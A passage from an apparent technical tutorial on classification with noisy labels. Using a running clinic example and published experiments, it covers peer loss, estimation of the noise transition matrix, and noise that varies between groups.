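(η̃(x) − q)(ℓ(+) − ℓ(−)) = (1 − e₊ − e₋)(η(x) − p)(ℓ(+) − ℓ(−))

where p is the prevalence, the true share of positives.

For the clinic in the running example, the 0-1 version gives these values.

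| Classifier | Disagrees with the records | Disagrees with mismatched records | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive (uncorrected model) | 29.3% | 44.0% | −0.147 |
| A and B positive (best classifier) | 38.7% | 56.0% | −0.173 |
| Nobody positive | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0 |

The uncorrected model scored better on the raw records, but peer loss ranks the best classifier first. Unlike backward correction, peer loss does not give the clinic an error rate, because converting the peer loss value of −0.173 into one requires knowing the noise rates.

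### What peer loss optimizes

The classifier's covariance with the true label is the average of f(x)(η(x) − p). It is largest when the classifier predicts positive wherever η(x) exceeds the prevalence p and negative elsewhere, so the cut-off is p instead of 1/2.

This is the rule that maximizes balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy among true positives and the accuracy among true negatives. Liu and Guo show the link by rewriting the covariance as

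Cov(f(X), Y) = p(1 − p)(1 − R₊ − R₋)

where R₊ is the share of true positives that the classifier misses and R₋ is the share of true negatives that it calls positive. Ordinary accuracy weights the two error rates by how common the classes are. Peer loss weights them equally, and the two goals coincide when p = 0.5.

The clinic's prevalence is 53%, and no group has a risk between 50% and 53%, so cut-offs of 50% and 53% give the same decisions. Suppose instead that the prevalence is 10%, with half the population at 15% risk and the other half at 5%. Peer loss would label the first half positive and be wrong about 45% of people, while predicting negative for everyone would be wrong about 10%. Liu and Guo prove that the excess error is at most |2p − 1|, where p is the prevalence. This bound is a useful 7 percentage points in the clinic but 80 points in this example.

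A cut-off of 10% is right if missing a case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and some screening programs might accept that ratio. But the prevalence determines the ratio, whatever the actual harms are.

Liu and Guo suggest balancing the dataset so that p is close to 0.5. This makes the classifier accurate for a balanced population, which may differ from the population it will be used on. If a developer resampled the true classes to equal size, the share of ill people among those with a 15% risk would rise to 61%, and the best classifier for the new sample would still classify them as positive. A developer who has only noisy labels cannot resample the true classes, and balancing the recorded labels leaves the cut-off at the original prevalence.

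The clinic could reach the same decisions more simply by training an ordinary model on its records and predicting positive whenever the model's output exceeds 0.32, the share of positive records. This works because η̃(x) exceeds q exactly when η(x) exceeds p. The prediction is positive for groups A and B, whose outputs are 0.54 and 0.36, and negative for C, whose output is 0.06. Neither this method nor peer loss needs the noise rates, because both aim for balanced accuracy.

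### The weight that restores ordinary accuracy

To recover ordinary accuracy, Liu and Guo multiply the peer term by a weight α:

ℓ_α = ℓ(f(x), ỹ) − α ℓ(f(x₁), ỹ₂)

With the 0-1 loss, predicting positive instead of negative at x changes the first term by 1 − 2η̃(x) on average and the peer term by 1 − 2q. Positive is therefore the better prediction when

η̃(x) > [1 − α(1 − 2q)] / 2

With α = 0 the cut-off on the noisy posterior is 1/2, as in uncorrected training, and with α = 1 it is q. Ordinary accuracy requires the cut-off that corresponds to a clean posterior of 1/2, which is (1 − e₊ + e₋)/2. Setting the two equal gives

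α* = (e₊ − e₋) / (1 − 2q)

In the clinic this is 0.4/0.36, or about 1.11, and it puts the cut-off at 0.3, the same value as in the previous section. Liu and Guo's theorem states the weight in another form:

α* = 1 − (1 − e₊ − e₋)(2p − 1)/(2q − 1)

Substituting q = e₋ + (1 − e₊ − e₋)p turns one formula into the other. With the clinic's numbers, the second formula gives 1 + 0.6 × 0.067/0.36, which is again 1.11.

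If p = 0.5, α* is 1 and the original peer loss is already right. If the noise rates are equal, α* is 0 and the ordinary loss is enough, which agrees with the earlier result for uniform noise. But if exactly half the recorded labels are positive, the weight has no effect on the cut-off, and Liu and Guo suggest discarding some of the examples recorded with one of the two labels. The weight can also be negative, although Liu and Guo define the weighted loss only for α of zero or more. For example, it is about −0.45 when the prevalence is 90%, e₊ = 0.2 and e₋ = 0.

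Setting α* therefore requires some knowledge of the noise rates, as Liu and Guo acknowledge. The clinic can count q from its records, so it only needs the difference e₊ − e₋, whereas backward correction needs both rates. Liu and Guo do not claim to have this knowledge, and they say that tuning α on validation data may improve performance. In their own experiments, the validation labels were noisy too.

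Whether tuning works depends on the score used to choose α. In the clinic, any weight between 0.78 and 2.44 gives the best classifier. But maximizing agreement with noisy validation records would give a weight below 0.78, because the uncorrected model matches the records better than the best classifier does. Maximizing balanced accuracy on the noisy records would give the same decisions as α = 1, whatever the noise rates are. To find α* itself, the clinic would need some clean labels or an estimate of e₊ − e₋ from elsewhere.

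### More than two classes

With K classes, Liu and Guo prove the invariance for a particular kind of noise. The probability that an example is wrongly recorded as class j must be the same for every other true class. Call it e_j, and let these probabilities sum to less than 1 over all classes. The noisy posterior of each class is then

η̃_j(x) = e_j + (1 − Σe_k) η_j(x)

All classes share one slope, so noise again multiplies the expected peer loss by a constant. The minimizer picks the class whose probability at x exceeds its overall frequency by the most. If all K classes are equally common, this is the most probable class at x.

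Many real labeling errors happen between similar classes, and there the invariance can fail. Suppose cat, dog, car and truck are equally common, and 40% of labels are swapped between cat and dog and between car and truck. If an image has a 40% chance of being a cat, 30% a car and 30% a truck given its features, the noisy posteriors are 0.24 for cat, 0.16 for dog and 0.30 each for car and truck. A classifier trained with peer loss would then predict car or truck, although cat is the most probable class. The problem disappears when the features almost determine the class, as they do for most clear photographs.

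*When Optimizing f-divergence is Robust with Label Noise* (Wei and Liu, 2020) places peer loss in a wider family of methods. These train a classifier to maximize the distance between the distribution of its predictions paired with their own labels and the distribution of its predictions paired with random labels. If the distance is total variation, the same classifier maximizes it with or without two-class label noise, and that classifier is the most accurate one when the classes are balanced. For yes-or-no predictions, total variation equals twice the absolute covariance between prediction and label, which is also the absolute value of the 0-1 peer loss, so the two methods have the same guarantee and the same limit.

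### Finite samples

For the 0-1 loss with weight α*, Liu and Guo state that with probability at least 1 − δ,

excess risk ≤ [(1 + α*) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)] √(2 log(2/δ) / n)

The factor in front is about 3.5 for the clinic, compared with 1 for clean labels with no peer term. The clinic would therefore need about 12 times as many examples to get the same bound.

The bound as stated is too optimistic. Its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value for a classifier chosen in advance, but applies it to whichever classifier looks best after training. A valid bound has to account for the number of candidates. With three groups, the clinic has eight possible classifiers, so 2/δ becomes 16/δ. With 10,000 records and 95% confidence, the upper bound on excess risk is then about 12 percentage points, if we treat the peer-loss terms as independent.

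Liu and Guo's second bound, for smooth losses, does include the complexity of the model class, through the term 4(1 + α*)L ℜ(F). The bound requires the weighted loss to be classification-calibrated. They prove calibration for losses such as the logistic when both noise rates are below 0.5, α is below 1, and α satisfies an equation that simplifies to α = α*. This result doesn't cover the clinic because its α* is above 1.

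### Experiments

Liu and Guo flipped labels in ten small public datasets and trained a small neural network on each. They compared peer loss with backward correction, which they gave the true noise rates. On a diabetes dataset of 768 patients, with e₊ = 0.3, e₋ = 0.1 and no balancing of the classes, accuracy was 75.0% without correction, 80.2% with backward correction and 85.6% with peer loss. When both rates were 0.4, backward correction did best at 68.5%, compared with 65.1% for peer loss and 58.3% without correction. Peer loss had its largest failure among the published results on an image-segmentation dataset with e₊ = 0.4 and e₋ = 0.2, where it reached 67.2%, compared with 75.5% for backward correction and 86.0% for another loss that needs no noise rates. On CIFAR-10, with 20% and 40% of labels wrong, peer loss was between one and two percentage points more accurate than ordinary cross-entropy.

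Wei and Liu later included peer loss in a larger comparison. Here backward and forward correction had to estimate T from the noisy data.

| Dataset and noise | No correction | Backward | Forward | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one e_j per recorded class, about 20% wrong | 85.7% | 72.7% | 77.1% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10, one e_j per recorded class, about 55% wrong | 71.4% | 54.4% | 64.2% | 83.4% |
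| CIFAR-10, swaps within pairs, about 40% wrong | 61.8% | 56.3% | 66.1% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, random flips at rate 0.7 | 68.3% | 38.6% | 54.4% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-100, random flips at rate 0.5 | 56.9% | 22.2% | 55.9% | 49.6% |
| Clothing images, real errors | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.8% | 72.6% |

Peer loss did best in the first three rows and on the clothing images, where the noise depends on the image and so no guarantee covers it. Under heavy random flipping, peer loss did worse than training without correction. Forward correction's weak results are probably due in large part to using an estimated matrix, since with the true T it beat uncorrected training at every CIFAR-10 flip rate in the rerun by Zhang, Lee and Agarwal. The table is therefore better evidence that T is hard to estimate than that forward correction is a poor loss.

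Researchers continue to develop losses that do not need noise rates. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) cites peer loss among its predecessors. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) extends a separate line of research that changes the shape of the loss and uses no mismatched pairs.

### Why peer loss produces confident predictions

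With cross-entropy in place of the 0-1 loss, peer loss has a side effect on the predicted probabilities. Let t be the model's score, the logarithm of the odds that it gives to the positive class. For cross-entropy, ℓ(+) − ℓ(−) is exactly −t, so the expected peer loss at x is

−(η̃(x) − q) t

This is a straight line in t and has no lowest point. In the clinic it is −0.22t for group A, −0.04t for group B and +0.26t for group C. A flexible model can always lower the loss by raising the scores of A and B and lowering that of C. The predicted probabilities approach 1, 1 and 0, while the correct ones are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Group B's probability approaches 1 more slowly than group A's.

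In *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) rewrote peer loss for a single example as its ordinary loss minus the average loss that the same prediction would have under labels drawn from the whole dataset. They then proved the general result that no prediction giving every class a positive probability can be optimal. With two classes, the optimal prediction must therefore be 0 or 1. With more, at least one class must have zero probability, but the model can still divide its probability among the rest.

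Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, explains the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the usual order of its arguments, which Liu reverses, the result is

expected peer loss = D(P ‖ Q) − D(P₀ ‖ Q) + a constant

P is the distribution of features with their own noisy labels, P₀ is the distribution of mismatched pairs, and Q is the distribution that the model implies. The first term pulls the model towards the noisy data, as ordinary cross-entropy does. The second term has a minus sign, so it rewards predictions that are far from independent of the noisy label, although Liu describes it as encouraging independence. The distance from independence grows without limit as the probability that the model gives some label approaches zero. In practice, programs cap the loss at a large value, which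 stops the scores from growing forever.

Cheng and colleagues regard the confidence as an advantage. A model that fits noisy labels tends to become less certain, and pushing it towards certainty counteracts this. The push also makes cross-entropy behave more like the 0-1 loss. Liu illustrates the benefit with two classes of points, one forming a disc and the other a ring around it. Ordinary training on labels with 20% noise blurs the boundary between them, while peer loss keeps it sharp even with 40% noise. The sharp boundary is correct because the disc and ring do not overlap, but in group B ill and healthy people share the same features, so no sharp boundary between them can be correct.

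How strongly peer loss pushes predictions toward 0 or 1 depends on α. For α below 1, the cross-entropy version has a minimum at a predicted probability of (η̃(x) − αq)/(1 − α), or at 0 or 1 if that value falls outside the range. If the population with 10% prevalence had the clinic's noise rates, a person with a true risk of 15% would get a prediction of 11.5% with α* = 0.45, but one that tends to 100% with α = 1. The behavior is worse for α above 1. With the clinic's α* of 1.11, the loss for anyone with a true risk between about 41% and 59% falls without limit as the prediction approaches either 0 or 1, so which one it approaches can depend on where training started.

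Ordinary training on noisy labels errs in the opposite direction, toward underconfidence. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a model's average confidence was 6.6 percentage points above its accuracy with clean labels and 24.3 points below it when 40% of labels were randomly wrong. The second figure comes from a single training run and also reflects a calibration step that used wrong labels. A doctor could not rely on the probabilities from either kind of training as they stand.

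If a model trained with the original peer loss predicts nearly 100% for a person, this indicates at best that people with the same features are ill more often than average. In group B, the prediction approaches 100% even though 40% of the people are healthy. For kinds of examples that appear only a few times in the training data, the model can even be wrong about whether illness is more common than average, as a later section explains. The prediction also doesn't show whether the person's own recorded label was correct. Nagaraj and colleagues estimate the chance of a mistake for each individual from an explicit noise model, so their method needs the noise rates that peer loss was designed to avoid.

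## Estimating the transition matrix from noisy data

Backward and forward correction need T, and peer loss needs the difference between the noise rates if the goal is ordinary accuracy. A clinic that has only its own records must estimate these rates from them, which requires an extra assumption because different noise rates can produce the same records.

### What the records alone can determine

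With unlimited records, the clinic in the running example would learn the noisy posteriors of groups A, B and C exactly (0.54, 0.36 and 0.06), but not how many ill people the records had missed. Each row of this table fits the records perfectly.

| e₊ | e₋ | Clean posterior, A | Clean posterior, B | Clean posterior, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.45 | 0.075 |
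| 0.4 (the truth) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.46 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.625 | 0 |

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it always produce different data. By that definition, T and η are not identifiable here. Every noisy posterior lies between e₋ and 1 − e₊, so the records limit e₊ to at most 0.46 and e₋ to at most 0.06. But any pair of rates within those limits fits the records, so the share of ill people in group B could be anything from 32% to 67%, and more records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

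Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example in which a single x has a 70% chance of being recorded as positive. This could happen if x is certainly positive and both noise rates are 0.3. It could also happen if x has a 0.7 probability of being positive, with e₊ = 0.1 and e₋ ≈ 0.233, since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 ≈ 0.7.

### Anchor points

An anchor point for a class is an example whose features make it certain to belong to that class. Suppose the clinic had a fourth group whose symptoms occur only in this disease. Everyone in the group would be ill, so every negative record in it would be an error, and the share of negative records would be e₊.

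Patrini and colleagues prove this for any number of classes. Their theorem assumes that each class i has an anchor point xⁱ and that the model is flexible enough to learn the noisy posterior accurately. It concludes that

T_ij = P(Ỹ = j | X = xⁱ)

For the proof, start from class-conditional noise, which gives at every x

P(Ỹ = j | X = x) = Σ_k T_kj P(Y = k | X = x)

At xⁱ, the clean probability is 1 for k = i and 0 for every other class, so the sum reduces to T_ij.

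The procedure that follows from the theorem needs no clean labels:

1. Train an ordinary network on the noisy labels, without correction.
2. For each class i, find the example to which the network gives the highest probability of a recorded label i. Treat it as the anchor point.
3. Take the network's full set of predicted probabilities for that example as row i of T.
4. Train again with backward or forward correction, using the estimated T.

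Step 2 needs a condition that is missing from the theorem. The probability of a recorded label i is a weighted average of T_1i, T_2i, ..., so it peaks at an anchor point for class i only if T_ii is the largest of these numbers. Patrini and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits break this condition in one case. When they flipped 20% of the labels in the affected classes, forward correction reached 97.7% accuracy with either the true or the estimated T. At 60%, using the estimated T instead of the true T lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 64.9%. The experiments swapped fives and sixes, so at the higher rate a true six was more likely than a true five to have the label five. The search would then pick a six as the anchor point for five, which probably explains much of the drop.

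### Why a single example is fragile

Each row of T is estimated from the network's probabilities for one example. Choosing the example with the highest probability for a class favors one whose estimate is too high by chance, so Patrini and colleagues used the example at the 97th percentile in most experiments. This worked very poorly on CIFAR-100, and they went back to the maximum there. They suggest that the small number of images per class may be the cause. Each class makes up only 1% of the images, so an example at the 97th percentile will usually belong to a different class.

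Neural networks also tend to be overconfident. No noisy posterior in the clinic can exceed 0.6, but a network that has fitted individual records may output nearly 1 for some patients, and the procedure would then estimate e₊ as close to zero. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, found this pattern on CIFAR-10 with 40% of each class's labels flipped to another class. The anchor method's average error per row of T, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences, was 0.391, compared with 0.400 for assuming no noise. Forward correction with this estimate was 65.4% accurate, and training without correction was 65.5%.

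Even a perfect estimate of the noisy posterior gives the wrong T if there are no anchor points. In the clinic, the procedure would treat group A as certainly ill and group C as certainly healthy, which gives e₊ = 0.46 and e₋ = 0.06, as in the last row of the table above. The errors in these two estimates happen to cancel in the cut-off on the noisy posterior, (1 − e₊ + e₋)/2, which stays at 0.3. All three groups therefore get the right decision, but a patient in group A would appear certain to be ill when the true probability is 0.9.

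### Methods that do not search for anchor points

Later methods estimate T and the classifier together. *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) takes a geometric approach. With three classes, every set of class probabilities is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Noise maps this triangle onto a smaller one, which has the rows of T as its corners and contains all the noisy posteriors. Many triangles could enclose the same points, and the method looks for the smallest. In practice, it adds a small multiple of the logarithm of T's determinant, which measures the triangle's size, to the forward-corrected loss.

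The smallest triangle is the true one if the clean posteriors are "sufficiently scattered". For three classes, this roughly means that the region they span contains the largest circle that fits inside the original triangle. This condition can hold even if no example belongs to a class with certainty. To test this, Li and colleagues removed the 10% of CIFAR-10 images in each class that looked most like anchor points and flipped 45% of the labels. The accuracy of forward correction with the anchor method fell from 77.4% on the full dataset to 53.9%, while the accuracy of their own method fell only from 88.5% to 84.5%.

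Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama assume that anchor points exist but do not try to find them. Noise makes the posteriors of different examples more alike. Groups A and C, for instance, differ by 0.8 in their clean posteriors and by 0.48 in their noisy ones. Among the combinations of T and classifier that fit the records, they therefore favor the one whose predictions differ most between examples. In the CIFAR-10 test above, one version of their method reduced the error in T from 0.391 to 0.016 and raised accuracy to 89.8%.

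Neither method would help the clinic. Li and colleagues prove that their assumption is weaker than the anchor-point assumption only when there are more than two classes. With two classes, as in the clinic's data, choosing either the smallest determinant or the most distinct predictions again gives e₊ = 0.46 and e₋ = 0.06.

Liu and colleagues prove that three noisy labels for the same example are necessary and sufficient to identify T at that x, up to a permutation of the classes. The labels must share the same invertible T, and their errors must be independent given the true class and the features. Two classes require three labels because there are three unknowns, η(x), e₊ and e₋, and each label adds one equation.

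If the clinic already knew that e₋ is 0, two tests per patient would be enough. In group B, 36% of people would test positive the first time and 21.6% both times. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.6, which is 1 − e₊. But if a low viral load made both tests miss the same infections, the ratio would be higher and the estimate of e₊ would be too low.

Most datasets have one label per example. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) describes a method that estimates T from how often the labels of an example and its two nearest neighbors agree. It assumes that all three examples share a true class. According to Liu and colleagues, this held for more than 99% of examples when the features came from a network trained on clean labels, and for roughly 80% when the network was trained on noisy ones. The assumption fails in group B, where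 patients have identical features but are ill or healthy independently of each other, so comparing three patients' records adds no information beyond the 36%.

Liu and colleagues also prove that one noisy label per example can be enough if the data have at least as many informative features as classes and these features are independent of each other within each class. The clinic has only one feature, so it doesn't meet the first condition.

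### Estimating T from a selected group

De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, replace the single anchor point with a group of examples. Selective classification lets a classifier abstain on hard cases. In the one-sided version there is one target class, and the classifier decides only which examples to accept as members of it. For each class i, the simpler of their two algorithms works as follows:

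1. Split the data into two halves.
2. On the first half, train a classifier to separate examples recorded as i from all the others. Use its scores to rank the second half.
3. Consider every cut-off that accepts at least a chosen minimum number of examples. Pick the one with the highest share of accepted examples recorded as i.
4. Estimate T_ij as the share of accepted examples recorded as j.

The scores only have to rank the examples correctly, which is easier than getting the probabilities right. The second algorithm replaces the ranking with a series of classifiers, each trained with a different penalty for rejecting an example, and keeps the one whose accepted group has the highest share of label i.

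De Juan and colleagues bound the error for a group chosen without looking at the second half. If m is the number of accepted examples and K the number of classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

largest error in row i ≤ C(R_γ + ε) + √(2 log(K/δ) / m)

where C = 2 / (T_ii − the largest T_ki for any other class k).

The first term is the bias. R_γ is the lowest possible share of examples that truly belong to another class in an accepted group containing at least a fraction γ of the population. ε measures how far the chosen group falls short of the best one, judged by the recorded labels. The factor C grows as the noise makes class i harder to distinguish from another class. With two classes, C is 2/(1 − e₊ − e₋).

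The square-root term is the sampling error, which shrinks as the group grows. A larger γ reduces it but usually includes more examples from other classes. If R_γ shrinks in proportion to γ, the best choice of γ gives an error of order n^(−1/3). If R_γ shrinks faster, the rate approaches n^(−1/2).

For the positive class, the clinic's best group is A, where 10% of people are healthy. The bias term is 3.33 × 0.1, or 0.33. The actual bias is 0.06, because the method estimates 1 − e₊ as 0.54 instead of 0.6. With 1,000 accepted people and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.09. More records would reduce the sampling error but not the bias, because no group in the clinic has a smaller share of healthy people than A.

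The same analysis gives a bound for the anchor method, with the sampling term replaced by the error in the estimated noisy posterior at the chosen point. In the worst case, no estimator can reduce that error faster than n^(−α/(2α+d)), where d is the number of features and α measures how smooth the posterior is. With α = 1 and 16 features, halving the error would take about 260,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much for a sampling error that shrinks as 1/√n.

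The number of features can still affect the new method through ε, because a classifier for many features may need more data to find a good group. In one test, though, de Juan and colleagues increased the number of features from 100 to 1,000 with 5,000 training examples, and the anchor method's error rose while the errors of both new algorithms stayed nearly flat.

The guarantee for the complete ranking algorithm is much weaker than the bound above, because the algorithm uses the same half of the data to choose its cut-off and to make the estimate. Its sampling term has an extra factor of 1,000 under the square root. For a dataset the size of MNIST with 3,500 accepted examples, this term is about 2.3, although no entry of T can be off by more than 1. The corresponding term for the second algorithm is about 0.07.

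The next table gives the average absolute error per entry of T for some of their results with artificial noise. Uniform noise spreads wrong labels evenly over the other classes, while flip noise moves labels from each class to one other class. Of the datasets, Letter contains descriptions of printed letters in 26 classes, and Satellite contains measurements of land in six. The last column gives the error of assuming that every label is correct.

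| Data and noise | Anchor method | Ranking algorithm | Penalty algorithm | Assuming no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% uniform | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.040 |
| Letter, random forest, 20% uniform | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Satellite, logistic regression, 20% uniform | 0.067 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.067 |
| CIFAR-10, 45% flip | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| MNIST, neural network, 45% flip | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.090 |
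| Satellite, random forest, 45% flip | 0.039 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.150 |

The new algorithms have their largest advantage on Letter, but the anchor method did worse there than assuming no noise. De Juan and colleagues ran it with the 97th percentile, and each letter makes up only about 4% of the data, so the chosen example probably lay near the edge of its class or outside it. The gains are smaller on CIFAR-10, where the comparison is fairer. Under 45% flip noise, the anchor method beat the ranking algorithm in four of seven comparisons and the penalty algorithm in two. The quality of the classifier also matters. With logistic regression on Satellite and 20% uniform noise, none of the three methods improved on assuming no noise.

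Both new algorithms assume class-conditional noise and train at least one classifier per class. De Juan and colleagues warn that rare classes may cause difficulty because the program has fewer examples to form a pure group from.

### What a wrong T does

Suppose the clinic assumes that its records miss 20% of ill people, when they actually miss 40%. Forward correction then fits 0.8p = 0.36 in group B and estimates the probability of illness as 0.45 instead of 0.6. Backward correction estimates an error rate of 0.45 for predicting negative in the group and 0.55 for predicting positive, when the true rates are 0.60 and 0.40. Either way, the model still classifies group B as negative, as it did without correction, and its overall error rate stays at 26.7%, although its predicted probabilities are closer to the truth.

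The clinic's own tests would not reveal the problem. Using the wrong T to correct for label noise, the clinic would estimate an error rate of 28.3% for this model and 31.7% for the best classifier, whose true error rate is 20%. Checking how well the model predicts the records would not help either, because the assumed noise rate of 20% fits the records as well as the true noise rate does.

Smaller errors can be harmless. With e₋ known to be 0, the model classifies all three groups correctly for any assumed e₊ between 0.28 and 0.46. Patrini and colleagues also found that small errors in T had only mild effects. Errors matter more when people's true probabilities are close to 1/2. If the clinic assumed an e₊ of 0.46, a group with a true probability of 0.47 would get an estimate of 0.52, and the model would wrongly classify it as positive.

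A small number of clean labels can be enough to estimate noise rates that the records alone don't determine. If the clinic looked up the records of 100 people known from a better test to have the disease, it could estimate e₊ to within about 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, which is enough to classify group B correctly. Patrini and colleagues similarly calculated T for their clothing images from 50,000 images that had both a clean and a noisy label, instead of using their anchor-point estimator.

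## Noise that varies between people and groups

A noise rate measured on a sample of the whole population is an average, so it can be exactly right for the population and still wrong for every group in it. A correction that uses this rate then biases predictions in different directions for different groups.

### Two clinics and one pooled rate

Suppose two clinics see the same number of patients. At each, half the patients have a 60% risk of the disease and half have a 40% risk, so both clinics have the same number of ill patients. Neither clinic records a healthy person as ill, but the first misses 20% of its ill patients and the second misses 60%. A developer pools the records, checks a sample of people known to be ill, and correctly finds that 40% of them are recorded as healthy. The developer then trains one model on all the data, with the clinic as a feature, and applies forward correction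 with e₊ = 0.4.

| Clinic and true risk | Share with a positive record | Corrected probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.80 | positive |
| First, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.53 | positive, should be negative |
| Second, 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.40 | negative, should be positive |
| Second, 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.27 | negative |

The correction divides every noisy posterior by 0.6, when it should divide by 0.8 at the first clinic and by 0.4 at the second. All the corrected probabilities are therefore a third too high at the first clinic and a third too low at the second. The average across both clinics is still 50%, the true prevalence, so checking the total would not reveal the error. The model misclassifies half of the patients at each clinic, compared with 40% for the best classifier.

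Backward correction with the pooled rate makes the same mistake. It estimates an error rate of 33.3% for this model and 40% for the best classifier, so it prefers the worse one. It also estimates 33.3% at each clinic, which suggests that the model serves both equally well, but the model finds every ill person at the first clinic and none at the second. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) gives another small example in which training on noisy labels makes a classifier look fair when it is not.

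Removing the clinic from the features would help here. Among all patients with a 60% risk, 36% have a positive record, and dividing 0.36 by 0.6 gives the correct risk of 0.6. But this works only if patients with the same features are split evenly between the clinics and if nothing else in the data, such as the type of scanner, reveals where a patient was seen.

The other remedy is to estimate a separate rate for each clinic. Decisions at the first clinic are correct for any assumed e₊ between 0.04 and 0.36, and those at the second for any between 0.52 and 0.68. These ranges do not overlap, so no single rate works for both. To be 95% confident that each estimate falls within its range, the developer would have to look up the records of roughly 25 people known to be ill at the first clinic and 145 at the second. The work grows with the number of groups, and if the noise also varies with age,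 viral load or image quality, there may be no natural set of groups to measure.

### Where the proofs break

Write T̄ for the pooled matrix. At a given x, the expected backward-corrected losses are

T(x) T̄⁻¹ ℓ

which equals ℓ for every prediction only if T(x) = T̄. The errors at the two clinics cancel for any model that treats the clinics alike, which is why the best classifier's estimate of 40% is correct. They do not cancel for a model that treats the clinics differently, and training compares both kinds.

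Forward correction finds the p that solves T̄ᵀp = T(x)ᵀη(x). The matrices on the two sides no longer match, so p generally differs from η(x). Sometimes no valid probability solves the equation. For a patient with a 90% risk at the first clinic, p would have to be 1.2, so the model would output 1.

Peer loss needs no noise rates, but Liu and Guo assume that flips do not depend on the features once the true class is known. Without that assumption, the covariance that peer loss maximizes becomes

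Cov(f(X), Ỹ) = Cov(f(X), e₋(X)) + Cov(f(X), (1 − e₊(X) − e₋(X))η(X))

The factor 1 − e₊ − e₋ now varies with X, so it cannot be taken outside the covariance. The new first term lowers the loss of a classifier that predicts positive wherever healthy people are often recorded as ill. This term is zero in the two-clinic example, but peer loss still fails. Computed on the recorded labels, peer loss is −0.10 for the model that calls everyone at the first clinic ill and nobody at the second, and −0.06 for the best classifier. On true labels, the values would be 0 and −0.10. Peer loss therefore selects the same wrong classifier as the pooled correction.

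*A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) restores the invariance by subtracting two covariance terms from peer loss. Computing these terms requires the labels the best classifier would give, which the method has to estimate. The method can tolerate some errors in these estimates because the terms are averages over many examples.

### Identical records from different truths

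The two clinics' records would look the same if both clinics missed 40% of ill people and the prevalence were 67% at the first and 33% at the second, and the pooled correction would then be right. This is the identifiability problem described in the previous section, and with instance-dependent noise it limits every method that uses only the records.

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove such a limit for two classes. They assume that e₊(x) + e₋(x) is at most ρ at every x, with ρ below 1. Their proof uses three kinds of example, here described as patients. Kind a is certainly ill, kind c is certainly healthy, and kind b is uncertain. With ρ = 0.5, the following two situations are possible for kind b:

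- Two thirds are ill, and the records miss a quarter of the ill.
- One third are ill, and the records list a quarter of the healthy as ill.

In both situations, half of the records for kind b are positive, but the best prediction is positive in the first and negative in the second. The learner cannot tell which situation it faces, however much data it has. Kinds a and c are anchor points, but they reveal only their own noise rates. Im and Grigas conclude that for every learning rule and every sample size, some problem of this type gives an expected excess risk of at least ρ/16.

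Im and Grigas also prove an upper bound for plain training, which minimizes the ordinary loss on the noisy labels. Its excess 0-1 risk over the best model in the class is at most 3ρ plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. Both bounds are proportional to ρ, so they describe plain training as optimal. But the upper bound is 48 times the lower one, and it exceeds 100% when ρ is above one third.

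For two classes, a more useful limit is that ignoring the noise raises the error rate by at most twice the share of wrong labels, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. This holds because the best classifier for the noisy labels can be wrong at x only if η(x) and η̃(x) lie on opposite sides of 1/2, and the distance between them is at most the share of labels that flip at x. In the two-clinic example, 20% of the labels are wrong, so the limit is 40 percentage points. The actual increase is 10 points, because plain training would classify everyone as healthy.

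### Relative signal strength

Zhu and colleagues describe more precisely where the unavoidable error lies. The earlier formula for their measure of signal covered two classes. For K classes, the relative signal strength at x is

M(x) = min over j of [max_i η̃_i(x) − η̃_j(x)] / [max_i η_i(x) − η_j(x)]

where 0/0 counts as infinite. The numerator is the lead that the most common recorded class has over class j, and the denominator is the lead that the most probable true class has over j. Suppose an image certainly shows a dog, and such images are recorded as dog 60% of the time, cat 30% and fox 10%. The signal is 0.3, because dog leads cat by only 0.3 in the records and by 1 in truth. If cat were the most common record, the signal would be zero.

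Ignoring ties, the signal is positive exactly when the most common recorded class is also the most probable true class. In the two-clinic example, the signal is zero for every patient with a 60% risk.

Now take all problems in which at least a share 1 − ε of the population has a signal above κ. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any learning rule, the worst of these problems gives an expected excess risk of at least

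(K − 1)ε/K + c/(κ√n)

where c is a constant. The second term vanishes as n grows and the first does not. With two classes the first term is ε/2, and with ten it is 0.9ε.

The proof of the first term uses a population with a share ε at a single point. Every record at that point shows class 1, but its true class is drawn at random from the K classes. The records contain no information about the draw, so any prediction there is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. Everywhere else the records indicate the right class, and the second term comes from standard learning theory with the error scaled by 1/κ.

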